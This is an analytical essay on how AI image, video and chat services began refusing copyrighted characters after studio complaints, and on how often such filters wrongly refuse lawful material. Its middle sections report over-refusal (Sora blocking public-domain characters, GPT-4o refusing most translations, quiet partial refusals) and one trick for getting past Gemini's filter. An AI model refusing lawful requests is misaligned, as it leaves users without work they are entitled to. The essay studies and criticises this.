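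Recognisable film characters create nearly as much legal pressure. The studios can sue over the picture itself, and Midjourney cannot count on the safe harbour that protected YouTube. But no US court has yet decided that an image generator is the direct infringer when a user asks for a character by name. If courts accept Anthropic's argument about prompts and extend it to images, *Cox* would leave studios with little except vicarious liability and claims that a company promoted infringement.

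The legal pressure is already weaker for material that users supply themselves or make with a model running on their own computers. A developer that has only published a model has no continuing control over it and earns nothing from a particular picture, so even vicarious liability is hard to establish. Actors and other people whose likeness is at stake have less legal power than film studios, at least until Congress passes something like the NO FAKES Act. Artists who object to imitations of their style have almost no legal power.

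*Cox* also lowers US upload platforms' risk of liability for their users' infringements. Justice Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that internet providers now have little reason to keep following the section 512 rules. The decision gives AI companies the same protection when their users infringe, but not for their own copying, where most of the money is at stake.

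## What AI companies changed after rights holders complained

Film characters are among the riskiest things an AI company can let its users make, so if complaints change what models refuse, letters from film studios should be among the first to have an effect. Between September 2025 and February 2026, several AI companies restricted their services, or promised to, soon after a rights holder objected. News reports often present the complaint as the cause, but at least one report has the events in the wrong order.

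### Sora 2's first ten days

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing the clips. Jackson (2025) reported that day, in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, that characters could appear in videos unless their rights holders opted out. By contrast, the app was supposed to show living people only if they had agreed.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
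|---|---|
| Days before the launch | OpenAI tells studios and talent agencies about the opt-out rule |
| 30 September | Sora 2 launches |
| 1 October (probably) | The talent agency WME tells its agents that it has opted out all its clients |
| First two days | OpenAI receives a wave of copyright complaints |
| By about 3 October | Disney has opted out |
| 3 October | Sam Altman promises owners more control, and Sora starts blocking more characters |
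| 6 October | The MPA publishes its statement |
| By about 10 October | The agencies CAA and UTA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have objected publicly |

Only complaints from the first three days can have influenced Altman's announcement. Gizmodo's *You Can't Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI's Sora Anymore* puts the Motion Picture Association (MPA) statement first and treats the new policy as OpenAI's response to it. But in that statement, *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), MPA chairman Charles Rivkin refers to a promise OpenAI had already made. He notes that OpenAI will offer owners more control "soon", the word Altman had used three days earlier. According to Lee and Masunaga's *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*, CAA, UTA and SAG-AFTRA also spoke out after the change. They may have affected how strictly OpenAI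 applied the new policy, but their public statements didn't cause it.

The earlier complaints are less well documented. The Los Angeles Times dates WME's memo only to a Wednesday, probably the day after the launch. The memo, which Music Business Worldwide quotes, concerned the likenesses of WME's clients, so it is weak evidence about cartoon characters. TheWrap quoted Disney's letter to OpenAI without dating it, but The Express Tribune, relying on Reuters' sources, reported in launch week that Disney had opted out. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* says complaints in the first two days "prompted" the restrictions but doesn't say who complained.

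Disney's opt-out seems to have had an effect. According to eWeek, users reported that Sora refused to generate Spider-Man and Darth Vader but still generated SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario. If OpenAI had simply guessed which owners were likely to sue, it would probably have blocked Mario too, because Nintendo, which owns him, has a reputation for suing people who copy its games. But these reports are scattered, and they don't show whether Sora would have generated Spider-Man before Disney opted out. The blocking also had gaps. TheWrap's reporter later got a video with TIE fighters, the spacecraft from Disney's *Star Wars* films, and Warner Bros. Discovery complained that characters from *Rick and Morty* were getting past the guardrails.

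It is less certain that complaints caused the wider change of 3 October, because OpenAI may already have planned it. Before the launch, OpenAI told some executives that both characters and likenesses would need an opt-in and told others the opposite, according to The Hollywood Reporter India. OpenAI may have told the first group its real plan, or only what would keep them calm. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* reports that talent agencies favoured the second explanation and accused OpenAI of being "purposely misleading". In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the launch, and that it was taking feedback from "users, rightsholders, and other interested groups".

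OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, since famous characters were helping to make the app a hit. A company is unlikely to restrict one of its most popular features after three days without outside pressure. But journalists were also applying pressure. Within a day of the launch, 404 Media had found videos of "Nazi SpongeBobs", which would have embarrassed OpenAI even if no rights holder had complained. The complaints probably led OpenAI to tighten its rules sooner, but it might have done so eventually without them.

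### Martin Luther King and Bryan Cranston

Sora's consent rule did not protect dead people. Users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and after OpenAI began blocking characters, one user made a video of him calling for an end to the blocks. In early October his daughter, Bernice King, publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him at the estate's request.

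This is the clearest case of a complaint causing a refusal, because OpenAI gave the request as its reason. The change was narrow. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that other estates could make the same request, so figures whose families did not object could remain available. The estate's claim did not depend on copyright. Many US states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's likeness, some for as long as 100 years, according to Fortune (2025).

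Sora users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent, and he complained to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, the agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails. They also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, as MPR News (2025) reported. OpenAI says it always intended to let actors control their likenesses. If so, Cranston's complaint made OpenAI enforce an existing rule rather than change it.

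By March 2026, a month before Sora closed, OpenAI was describing several such protections as standard. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) lists measures to block public figures who have not agreed to appear, a block on music that imitates living artists, and a promise to honour takedown requests from creators. The document doesn't show which of them began with a complaint.

### Gemini before and after Disney's letter

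Disney sent Google a 32-page cease-and-desist letter on or just before 11 December 2025, the day it announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* reports that Disney said it had been raising concerns for months without meaningful progress. Disney demanded that Google stop producing pictures of its characters immediately, build systems to prevent more of them, and stop training models on Disney's work.

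Google acted quickly on YouTube, removing dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters by Friday 12 December, according to Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube*. Its chatbot Gemini, which makes pictures with a model called Nano Banana, took much longer to change. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* describes easily generating Disney characters on 13 and 23 December. In January the trade publication Deadline got high-quality pictures of Yoda, Iron Man, Elsa and Winnie-the-Pooh, but the same prompts failed in February, according to Inside the Magic's *AI Escalates Showdown With Disney, Blocks Prompts Tied to the Mouse*.

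The refusals therefore became known in February, between 52 and 79 days after 11 December. Cherlow and Shraga (2026), in *From Template to Cautionary Tale*, write that Google added guardrails "in short order", but that phrase better describes what happened on YouTube. The safe harbour may explain part of the difference, since it rewards YouTube for prompt removals but not Gemini for refusals. Google may also have needed time to build the filter. Android Authority found that the filter caught subtle requests as well as explicit ones, so it was more than a list of names.

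Gemini's refusal message is unusually informative because it attributes the refusal to outsiders' concerns. Users saw that Gemini could not make the picture "due to concerns from third-party content providers", and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, got the same message when it tested Gemini. Sora's message in October had referred only to "similarity to third-party content", and 404 Media received it after asking for Dracula, a character from an 1897 novel. Gemini's wording fits the sequence of events well, since Disney had just sent a long letter raising such concerns, although Google also has a reason to blame somebody else for an unpopular refusal and may show the same message whenever a picture resembles protected material.

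In *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, Haughton found that Gemini refused Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana but still made images of Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck at Disney's theme parks. The earliest versions of Mickey and Minnie, from 1928, are in the public domain in the United States, but Donald, who first appeared in 1934, is still protected, so expired copyright can't explain the difference. According to TechRadar, users could also get around Gemini's refusals by uploading a photograph of Buzz Lightyear and asking for a toy figurine of him.

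A parent who asked Gemini for an Elsa birthday card could have gotten one in January but probably not in February. Gemini might have made a Donald Duck card in either month.

### ByteDance's promise and Character.AI's removals

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026. Users were soon sharing videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). The next day, Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of its characters. Paramount Skydance, whose characters include SpongeBob, sent one too. On 15 February, ByteDance said it was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards", according to Newswav's *ByteDance says it will add safeguards to AI video tool Seedance 2.0*.

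ByteDance did not say what those steps were. WDWNT's *ByteDance Improving IP Safeguards in AI Model* also quotes it as having "heard the concerns", so the complaints are an obvious cause of the promise. It is less clear whether Seedance refused anything new. On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony had also written by then. The MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and set a deadline of 27 February, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

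The MPA based its accusation partly on videos from social media. These are good evidence that Seedance had copied its members' characters but poor evidence that ByteDance had broken its promise, since a clip posted on 19 February may have been made on the 14th. In March the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that ByteDance had not said what specific changes it planned to make. The MPA's later agreement with the company suggests the studios got something they wanted, but it doesn't establish what the model refuses, as a test would.

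Character.AI, whose users create and share chatbots, responded faster than Google had with Gemini. Disney sent a letter telling it to remove bots based on Disney characters, and according to TheWrap, it did so within about ten days at most. The letter seems very likely to have prompted the removals, but they were closer to takedowns than to refusals, because Character.AI removed particular bots that users had already made, much as YouTube removes videos. The removals don't show whether the underlying model would refuse to talk like Elsa if someone asked it to in an ordinary chat.

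### Other explanations for the timing

AI companies change their services often enough that some changes will follow a complaint by chance. If a company updates its filters at random times, once a month on average, there is a 37% chance of at least one update in the two weeks after any given letter. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that a complaint caused a change. The evidence is much stronger if the update blocks the complainant's characters but not other owners' characters.

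Lawsuits against other companies might explain some changes. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued Midjourney and MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and Google could have learned about those cases without a letter from Disney. But if fear of similar lawsuits had led Google to block famous characters, it should have blocked Universal's as well as Disney's. In February, Gemini generated Shrek, who belongs to Universal's DreamWorks studio, when Android Authority asked for him. One character is a small sample, but the result counts against this explanation.

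According to Android Authority, Google's tools were still drawing Disney characters in December 2025, while ChatGPT refused to create copyrighted ones. The companies differed even though both knew about the same lawsuits.

Licensing is hard to separate from complaints because the same studios often pursue both. Sag told Fortune (2025) that AI companies must either "aggressively filter" prompts and outputs or strike deals with rights holders. Legal experts told Lee and Masunaga that the outcry over Sora might be a strategy to push OpenAI into such deals. OpenAI's executives had been courting Disney and other studios since the year before, and may have respected Disney's opt-out partly because they wanted its business.

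Disney's licensing deal with OpenAI may better explain why Disney sent Google the letter than why Gemini began refusing the requests. The deal made OpenAI the only AI company with a licence for the characters in its first year, and that exclusivity is worth less if Google lets everyone generate the same pictures. Disney therefore had a new reason to press Google in December, after months of complaints that had achieved little. On this account, the letter still led to the refusals. The account also suggests that complaining privately may not be enough, although Google might have been working on the problem all along.

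Sora's filter is more likely than Gemini's to have been planned before the complaints. A general filter would normally cover many owners at once, and by 8 October Sora was refusing all sorts of characters, whereas in February Gemini seems to have singled out Disney. ByteDance spoke of strengthening its current safeguards, so it evidently had some before Disney wrote, and its engineers may have expected to improve them after the launch anyway.

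Among the copyright cases, Gemini offers the best evidence that a complaint changed what a model refuses. Deadline ran the same prompts before and after, the refusal message mentioned outside concerns, and at least one character from another studio was still available. The evidence would be stronger if Deadline had also tested Shrek in January.

### A test with comparison characters

A better test would run the same prompts every week, so that results from before a letter already exist when somebody sends one. It would include characters whose owners complained and equally famous characters whose owners did not. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the refusal rates for the complainant's characters before and after the letter, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the rates for the silent owners' characters. The estimated effect of the letter is

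(*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*S*₂ − *S*₁)

Suppose refusals rise from 5% to 85% for Disney's characters and from 5% to 25% for everyone else's. Disney's rate has risen by 80 percentage points, but the AI company was becoming stricter in general, so 20 of those points would probably have come without the letter. The letter's estimated effect is the remaining 60 points. Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It relies on the assumption that refusals would have risen by the same amount for both groups without the letter.

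Running the prompts on other companies' models as well would help to separate the rival explanations, which predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Complainant's characters, company that got the letter | Silent owners' characters, same company | Complainant's characters, other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | More refusals | Little change | Little change |
| Lawsuits elsewhere | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |
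| A general filter already planned | More refusals | More refusals | Little change |
| Licence talks with the complainant | More refusals | Little change | Little change |

The first and last rows are identical, so the test can't use the characters a company blocks to tell whether it was responding to a letter or to licence talks. It would also need the dates of the talks. A deal that falls through could help too. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and Disney withdrew from their deal before users had received any of the licensed characters. If Google had been refusing Disney's characters only because OpenAI had exclusive rights, it should have become more willing to draw them afterwards, whereas a fear of being sued should have kept its refusals the same.

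Testing more of Disney's characters would not make the result much more certain, but studying more complaints would. A company may block 200 Disney characters in a single decision, so they don't count as 200 independent results. Suppose a tester follows ten similar owners, one of them sends a letter, and the company then blocks only that owner's characters. If the company had chosen an owner at random, it would have chosen the complainant one time in ten. The same result at three companies, after letters from different owners, would happen by chance only one time in 1,000.

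The comparison could also underestimate the effect of complaints. After a letter from Disney, Google's lawyers may decide to block Universal's characters before Universal writes. The refusal rate for silent owners' characters would then rise because of Disney's letter, so the formula would subtract some of the effect it is supposed to measure, and the pattern would look like a general filter. The tester could partly correct for this by comparing refusal rates for the same silent owners' characters at companies that did and did not receive a letter.

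Rights holders also choose when to complain. Disney is most likely to send a letter when a new model copies its characters unusually well, and by then engineers may already be about to fix the worst failures. Measuring refusal rates weekly would show whether they were already rising before the letter arrived.

Testers should run each prompt many times, since an image generator can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next minute. Some prompts should name the character and others only describe it, to distinguish a list of blocked names from a filter that recognises the picture. Testers should use both the public app and the API, because the filter may cover only one of them. They should count a blonde princess who merely resembles Elsa separately from refusals and copies.

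Outsiders may not know when a complaint arrived or what the complainant asked for. In 2023 the Financial Times wrote that Disney had reported concerns about the image generator in Microsoft's Bing. 404 Media could not tell from that story what Disney's report to Microsoft had involved. When 404 Media's reporter typed "Disney" into the generator, it produced an image of Donald Duck in front of the company's castle. Disney may have asked Microsoft to block only its logo, or Microsoft may have ignored a broader request. Without seeing the request, outsiders could not tell which had happened, however thoroughly they tested the generator.

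Repeating the March 2026 tests by Hoag and colleagues would give a before-and-after comparison for letters that owners have sent since. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies* provides a baseline for a smaller claimant. Its reporter tried to recreate the illustrator's characters with ChatGPT and Gemini while the illustrator was still "seriously considering" a lawsuit. If the illustrator sends OpenAI and Google a formal demand, anyone can run the prompts again a few weeks later.

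## How much lawful material is refused?

A complaint may lead an AI company to refuse requests that it should already have been refusing. When Gemini stopped drawing Elsa, it was over-blocking only to the extent that the pictures would have been lawful. There appears to be no good published estimate of how often AI services refuse lawful requests on copyright grounds. Better figures exist for upload platforms, because researchers can examine the file a claimant complained about.

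### Mistaken takedown notices in 2013

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from a public archive of more than 108 million, all from May to October 2013. Law students compared each complaint with the material it targeted. Nearly all the requests asked Google to remove a link from its web search results, and the archive contained none of the requests sent to YouTube.

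In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the link clearly led to the wrong work. A British music trade body acting for the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and an agent protecting HBO's series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. If the sample is representative, Google received about 4.5 million such requests in six months. The researchers also found reason to question 28.4% of the requests. Often the claimant hadn't properly identified the work or the copy, and 7.3% targeted material that might have had a fair use defence.

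A questionable request may still be justified. More than two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing sites, where most of the material was probably infringing. But in 26% of cases the students couldn't examine the targeted material, usually because it had disappeared, so they gave the claimant the benefit of the doubt. Google helped fund the study, though Urban and colleagues write that it had no say in the methods or results.

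The error rate also depended heavily on who complained. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% were questionable. One person sent more than half of the 1,732 requests, all probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the figure was 36.8%. The 4.2% from 2013 therefore should not be used as an estimate of how often AI services wrongly refuse material.

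### Why so few uploaders dispute a claim

YouTube's figures are more recent and look much better. Arnórsson and colleagues, citing the company's transparency report, give about 2.5 billion Content ID claims for 2025. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them and won 67% of those disputes. That is roughly 12.8 million disputes and 8.5 million wins, so disputes overturned about 0.34% of all claims.

This could mean that Content ID is very accurate, or that most people with a good case never dispute. Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong and *d* the share of wronged uploaders who file a dispute. If they all win, and nobody else does, then

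*e* × *d* = 0.34%

The published counts are equally consistent with 1% of claims being wrong and about a third of the wronged uploaders disputing them, or with 10% being wrong and only about one in 30 disputing them.

Some older figures suggest that uploaders give up easily. Google reported that in the second half of 2023, 94% of uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal, although 54% of the appeals that claimants received succeeded. The uploaders who appealed probably had stronger cases, so the others might have succeeded less often. But the companies Urban and colleagues interviewed described the formal counter-notice under US law as impractical and rarely used, partly because it exposes honest users to lawsuits.

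Many uploaders may not care enough to dispute even an obviously wrong claim. Most Content ID claims leave the video up and redirect its advertising revenue, so an uploader whose home video earns no money loses nothing.

Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was wrong, because an uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't respond in time. Arnórsson and colleagues mention a study of 29 successful disputes in which claimants released eight claims and let the other 21 expire.

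A better approach is to upload material whose legal status is known. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 790 recordings of classical works to YouTube as private videos with a blank screen. The compositions were in the public domain, and the performers had released the recordings under licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. Content ID should have claimed none of them, but it claimed 359, or 45%.

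The software identified the right composition in 93% of the claims but the wrong recording in all of them. It might, for example, mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for another artist's 2010 recording. Old classical music is unusually hard to match because many orchestras have recorded the same pieces, so the rate for all uploads is surely much lower. Still, no one would have predicted a rate of 45% for any kind of music from a dispute rate of half a percent.

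There isn't even a dispute rate for AI refusals, so researchers who want to know how often AI services refuse lawful requests must do what the music researchers did and send requests that they know can be answered lawfully.

### Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula

404 Media reported the best-known examples, in which Sora 2 refused to generate Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula. At least the earliest version of each character is in the public domain in the United States, where copyright in works of this age lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication. A later film or redesign has its own copyright, which covers whatever it added.

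| Character | Free to use in the US | Still under copyright in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | The black-and-white mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) | Later redesigns, such as the Mickey of *Fantasia* (1940) |
| Winnie the Pooh | A. A. Milne's book of 1926, with E. H. Shepard's drawings | Colour pictures of Pooh in a red shirt, first published in 1932, and Disney's films, which began in 1966 |
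| Dracula | Bram Stoker's novel of 1897 | What Universal's film of 1931 added, until the end of this month |

Refusing a request for Steamboat Willie looks like a clear mistake, because the name refers to the version of Mickey Mouse that anyone may copy. Disney still has trademarks in Mickey Mouse, but these mainly stop people from misleading customers about who made a product.

Pooh is less clear. A user who types only "Winnie the Pooh" would probably get Disney's bear in the red shirt, which is far more common in pictures and films than Shepard's. A lawful request may therefore produce an unlawful output. Sora could have solved this by drawing the 1926 bear or asking which one the user wanted. A company that serves the whole world also has to deal with other countries' laws. In Britain, copyright lasts 70 years after the creator's death, so Milne's text is protected until the end of 2026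 and Shepard's drawings until the end of 2046.

Dracula presents a similar problem on a smaller scale. The reporter asked for an image of him in Paris. Stoker died in 1912, so the novel is out of copyright in Britain too. The model might have borrowed from Universal's 1931 film, but Universal hardly owns the idea of a vampire count in a cape.

These refusals show that Sora blocked some lawful requests, but not how many. Collecting more examples from social media wouldn't help much, because people share strange refusals more readily than ordinary ones.

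### Tests of AI models on lawful material

Most tests of copyright filters only check for material that gets through. Each of the 1,809 prompts that Hoag and colleagues used named or described a character, celebrity or logo. They included no ordinary requests for comparison, so the results can't show whether a model that refuses half the prompts is careful or would refuse half of all requests. Their list also includes Mickey Mouse without separating the 1928 version from later ones, so a correct answer to a request for Steamboat Willie could count as a failure.

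The closest thing to a test on licensed material is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), though it was designed to find which political and social topics chatbots avoid. The researchers asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, which anyone may republish if they credit the source and keep the same licence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English.

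Some of the GPT refusals wrongly cited copyright for freely licensed text, but most gave other reasons. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the page's length, even though the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. If the stated reasons are accurate, the share of pages refused over copyright was probably well below the totals. Dai and colleagues doubt that they are, because the models refused some pages for reasons that applied equally to pages they repeated.

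The totals also leave out quiet refusals, in which a model appears to comply but drops or rewrites part of the text, or an image generator returns a blonde princess when asked for Elsa. If developers replace open refusals with quiet ones, the measured refusal rate will fall even though users get no more of what they asked for.

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* is the largest recent test on quoted material. It followed SHIELD (2024), which used only text. The newer test showed 12 models pictures of book pages, news stories, song lyrics and software manuals and asked for four things. The results for text without a copyright notice varied widely.

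| Request | GPT-4o refused | Claude 3.7 refused | Gemini 2.0 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the text | 91% | 22% | 0.09% |
| Extract part of it | 53% | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase it | 8% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Translate it | 95% | 3% | 1.1% |

The paper treats all four requests as infringing and a higher refusal rate as better behaviour, though it says it isn't applying a strict legal test. This assumption generously favours rights holders. A reader who photographs a page of a French novel to find out what it means and a pirate publisher both ask for a translation, and a reviewer who needs two sentences from a long article asks for an extract. GPT-4o's 95% refusal rate may therefore be mostly good compliance or mostly over-blocking, depending on who asks and why, and the test can't distinguish between them.

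The same researchers tested their own filter, CopyGuard, on lawful requests. It refused none of the requests in sets of 80 involving text not under copyright, and none of the requests to summarise or comment on protected text. However, zero refusals in 80 requests is still compatible with a true rate of wrongful refusal of up to about 3.7%.

CopyGuard also has a weakness that this check may have missed. When CopyGuard finds a copyright notice, it treats the text as protected without checking further. A modern paperback of *Pride and Prejudice* usually carries a notice because the publisher owns the introduction and the cover. A reader who photographs the copyright page along with Jane Austen's first chapter, and asks for the chapter as plain text, might well be refused even though the chapter is in the public domain.

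Researchers have studied over-blocking by image generators more directly, though mostly where the blocking is for reasons other than copyright. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in nine categories that include copyright, privacy and violence. One asks for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The team tested four image models on some of these prompts and on a matching set of harmful ones.

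Models that were better at avoiding harmful pictures also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this follows from the scoring, since a model that refused everything would rank first on both measures. Still, a high refusal rate in a copyright test isn't necessarily good, because the model may also be refusing lawful requests.

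In one of *OVERT*'s two privacy categories, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 22% of the harmless prompts through OpenAI's programming interface and 91% through a ChatGPT-based website. The model was nominally the same both times, so most of the difference probably came from whatever filters OpenAI had put around it. Both rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse.

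Chatbots rarely refuse a request just because it mentions a book. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) put 17 questions about each of 400 books to six chatbots, which refused 0.07% of the 40,800 requests. The rate was 0.13% for the half of the books that had faced restrictions. This suggests that over-blocking is mainly a risk when someone asks for the text or pictures themselves, although the study didn't test copyright.

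Very few tests measure both kinds of mistake on the same model. CoTaEval, a 2024 project, was an early attempt to do so for text. It compared methods of stopping a model from reproducing particular works and checked whether the model could still answer questions about them. Most later work has again measured only one kind. For example, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) found that AI agents often chose copyrighted photographs when public-domain ones would have done as well, but it did not test whether agents also reject photographs they are free to use.

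A proper test would use pairs of requests that differ only in their legal status. One prompt could ask for the Mickey of 1928 and the other for the Mickey of 1940. For text, a tester could ask for two lines of a song to discuss in a review, and then for the whole song. A service following copyright law would refuse only the second request in each pair, so one that refuses both is reacting to the name of the character or song.

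### How an accurate filter can be mostly wrong

Even a filter that makes few mistakes can refuse more lawful requests than infringing ones, because most requests are lawful. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 2% infringe, and its filter refuses 95% of the infringing requests and 5% of the lawful ones. It would refuse 19,000 infringing requests and 49,000 lawful ones.

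| | Infringing requests | Lawful requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 19,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 |
| Answered | 1,000 | 931,000 | 932,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter is right 95% of the time, and yet 72% of its refusals are mistakes. If *i* is the share of requests that infringe, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *w* the share of lawful requests that it wrongly stops, the share of refusals that are mistakes is

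*w*(1 − *i*) / (*w*(1 − *i*) + *c* × *i*)

This makes it easy for people to misunderstand each other when they discuss the same filter. A developer can truthfully call it 95% accurate, while a studio can complain about the 1,000 infringing pictures that got through and a user can complain that most refusals are wrong.

The filter is still worth keeping if, as in an earlier example, each infringing picture costs the studio $5 and each lawful one is worth $1 to the user. On those values, it prevents $95,000 of harm and destroys $49,000 of value. A better filter would be worth much more.

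The most effective improvement is to apply the filter to fewer requests. Suppose a quick first check finds the 100,000 requests that could involve someone else's work, including all 20,000 infringing ones. If the filter examines only those, it wrongly stops 5% of the 80,000 lawful requests, or 4,000 instead of 49,000, and mistakes make up 17% of its refusals. But those 80,000 are the difficult lawful requests, such as parodies and public-domain characters, and a real filter would probably wrongly stop more than 5% of them.

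Getting there by accuracy alone is much harder. If the filter examines everything, it can refuse no more than about 0.2% of lawful requests for only a tenth of its refusals to be mistakes. To show such a low rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 1,400 lawful requests in a row without a wrongful refusal, and CopyGuard's sets contained 80. Copyright tests that use only infringing requests provide no evidence about this rate, however large they are.

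### What European law offers an uploader

The EU has gone furthest in protecting uploaders from filters. When it adopted Article 17, which makes large platforms liable for unlicensed uploads, Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the parts that lead to filtering. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the court refused, but only because the law also protects lawful uploads. It held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression, and that a platform need not block an upload in advance if it would have to assess for itself whether the upload was lawful.

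This would be a sensible rule for what a generative service refuses. A filter could still block a request for the complete lyrics of a current hit, where there is little to assess, but not every request containing the word "Elsa", because some of those are for parodies or for cards to children of that name. But the ruling doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a court would still have to decide whether 5% is too high.

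The ruling also doesn't apply to most refused prompts. Article 17 covers services that store and share what users upload, and a chatbot that answers one person privately isn't doing that. The ruling limits what the law can make a platform block, so it doesn't help people refused under a company's own rules, which account for most refusals by AI companies.

If a platform removes a user's post or suspends an account, the EU's Digital Services Act lets the user take the case to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform usually pays the fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

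A dispute body could be useful if it reviewed rules instead of single requests. Ninety days is too long to wait for a birthday card, and no company would willingly pay for a review of a picture worth five cents. But if someone complained that a service refuses the 1928 Mickey Mouse, one decision would settle the matter for everybody who asks for him. The body would need a record of the prompt, the date and the reason for the refusal, which the service could easily give the user. Sora's reason for refusing Dracula, "similarity to third-party content", isn't specific enough because it doesn't identify the work that the picture supposedly resembles.

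### Letting users explain themselves first

Germany tried a faster approach in its 2021 law implementing Article 17. A platform that is about to block an upload automatically must tell the uploader and let them mark the use as lawful, for example as a quotation or parody. If the upload uses less than half of the other work and combines it with something else, it normally stays online until someone has decided the rights holder's complaint. The one-half limit doesn't apply to pictures. Very short extracts, such as 15 seconds of a film or 160 characters of text, don't need the mark. An uploader who repeatedly marks uploads wrongly loses the option for a while.

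When a service refuses a prompt, it could show a list of reasons and let the user go ahead after picking one. This could work because it takes a few seconds and supplies information that the filter lacks.

In the example above, the filter refused 49,000 lawful requests and 19,000 infringing ones. Suppose 40% of the users with lawful requests choose a reason, and 10% of the users with infringing requests choose one dishonestly. The service then releases 19,600 lawful pictures and 1,900 infringing ones. Even if both groups were equally likely to choose a reason, 72% of the released pictures would be lawful, because most of the refused requests were lawful.

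The scheme fails if dishonest users are much more likely than others to tick the box. Someone who sells Elsa T-shirts has more reason to learn which box to tick than a parent who wants one card. If 80% of the infringing users and only 20% of the others ticked a box, the service would release 15,200 infringing pictures and 9,800 lawful ones. The German penalty for repeated false marks would help, but only on services that require an account.

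Liability is a bigger obstacle. German law protects the platform from liability while an upload that meets these conditions stays online, so the platform can safely believe the uploader. An AI company has no such protection, and if a user falsely claimed to be making a parody, the ticked box would be a weak defence against a lawsuit from Disney. Few developers are likely to offer the choice for parodies without legal protection.

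Public-domain characters are a more promising place to start, because the service can check the user's claim. If someone asks for the 1928 Mickey, the service can add that date to the prompt, generate the picture and compare it with later versions before releasing it. It would not have to guess what the user intends, and anyone could easily point out a mistake. More characters would become available each January, though Elsa, who first appeared in 2013, would not be among them until 2109.

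## Do large claimants get more protection?

YouTube searches every new upload for a film studio's work, but most other rights holders must find copies themselves or use a weaker tool. If AI companies treat claimants as YouTube does, a large studio should find it easier than an independent artist to get its characters blocked, or to earn money by allowing their use.

### Who may use Content ID

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports how many rights holders used each of YouTube's three main tools for them that year.

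| Tool | Who can use it | Users in 2025 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID | Companies that YouTube approves | 4,454, out of 7,626 approved | Checks every upload, then blocks it, tracks it or takes its advertising revenue |
| Copyright Match Tool | Creators in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme, or with a valid takedown behind them | 173,338 | Finds re-uploads of a creator's videos, which the creator can ask YouTube to remove |
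| Public web form | Any copyright owner | 295,531 | Asks YouTube to remove particular videos |

The 4,454 Content ID users accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, averaging about 562,000 claims each. Users of the web form averaged about nine removals each, based on TorrentFreak's figures. Some of this gap exists because people copy a major label's music much more often than other work.

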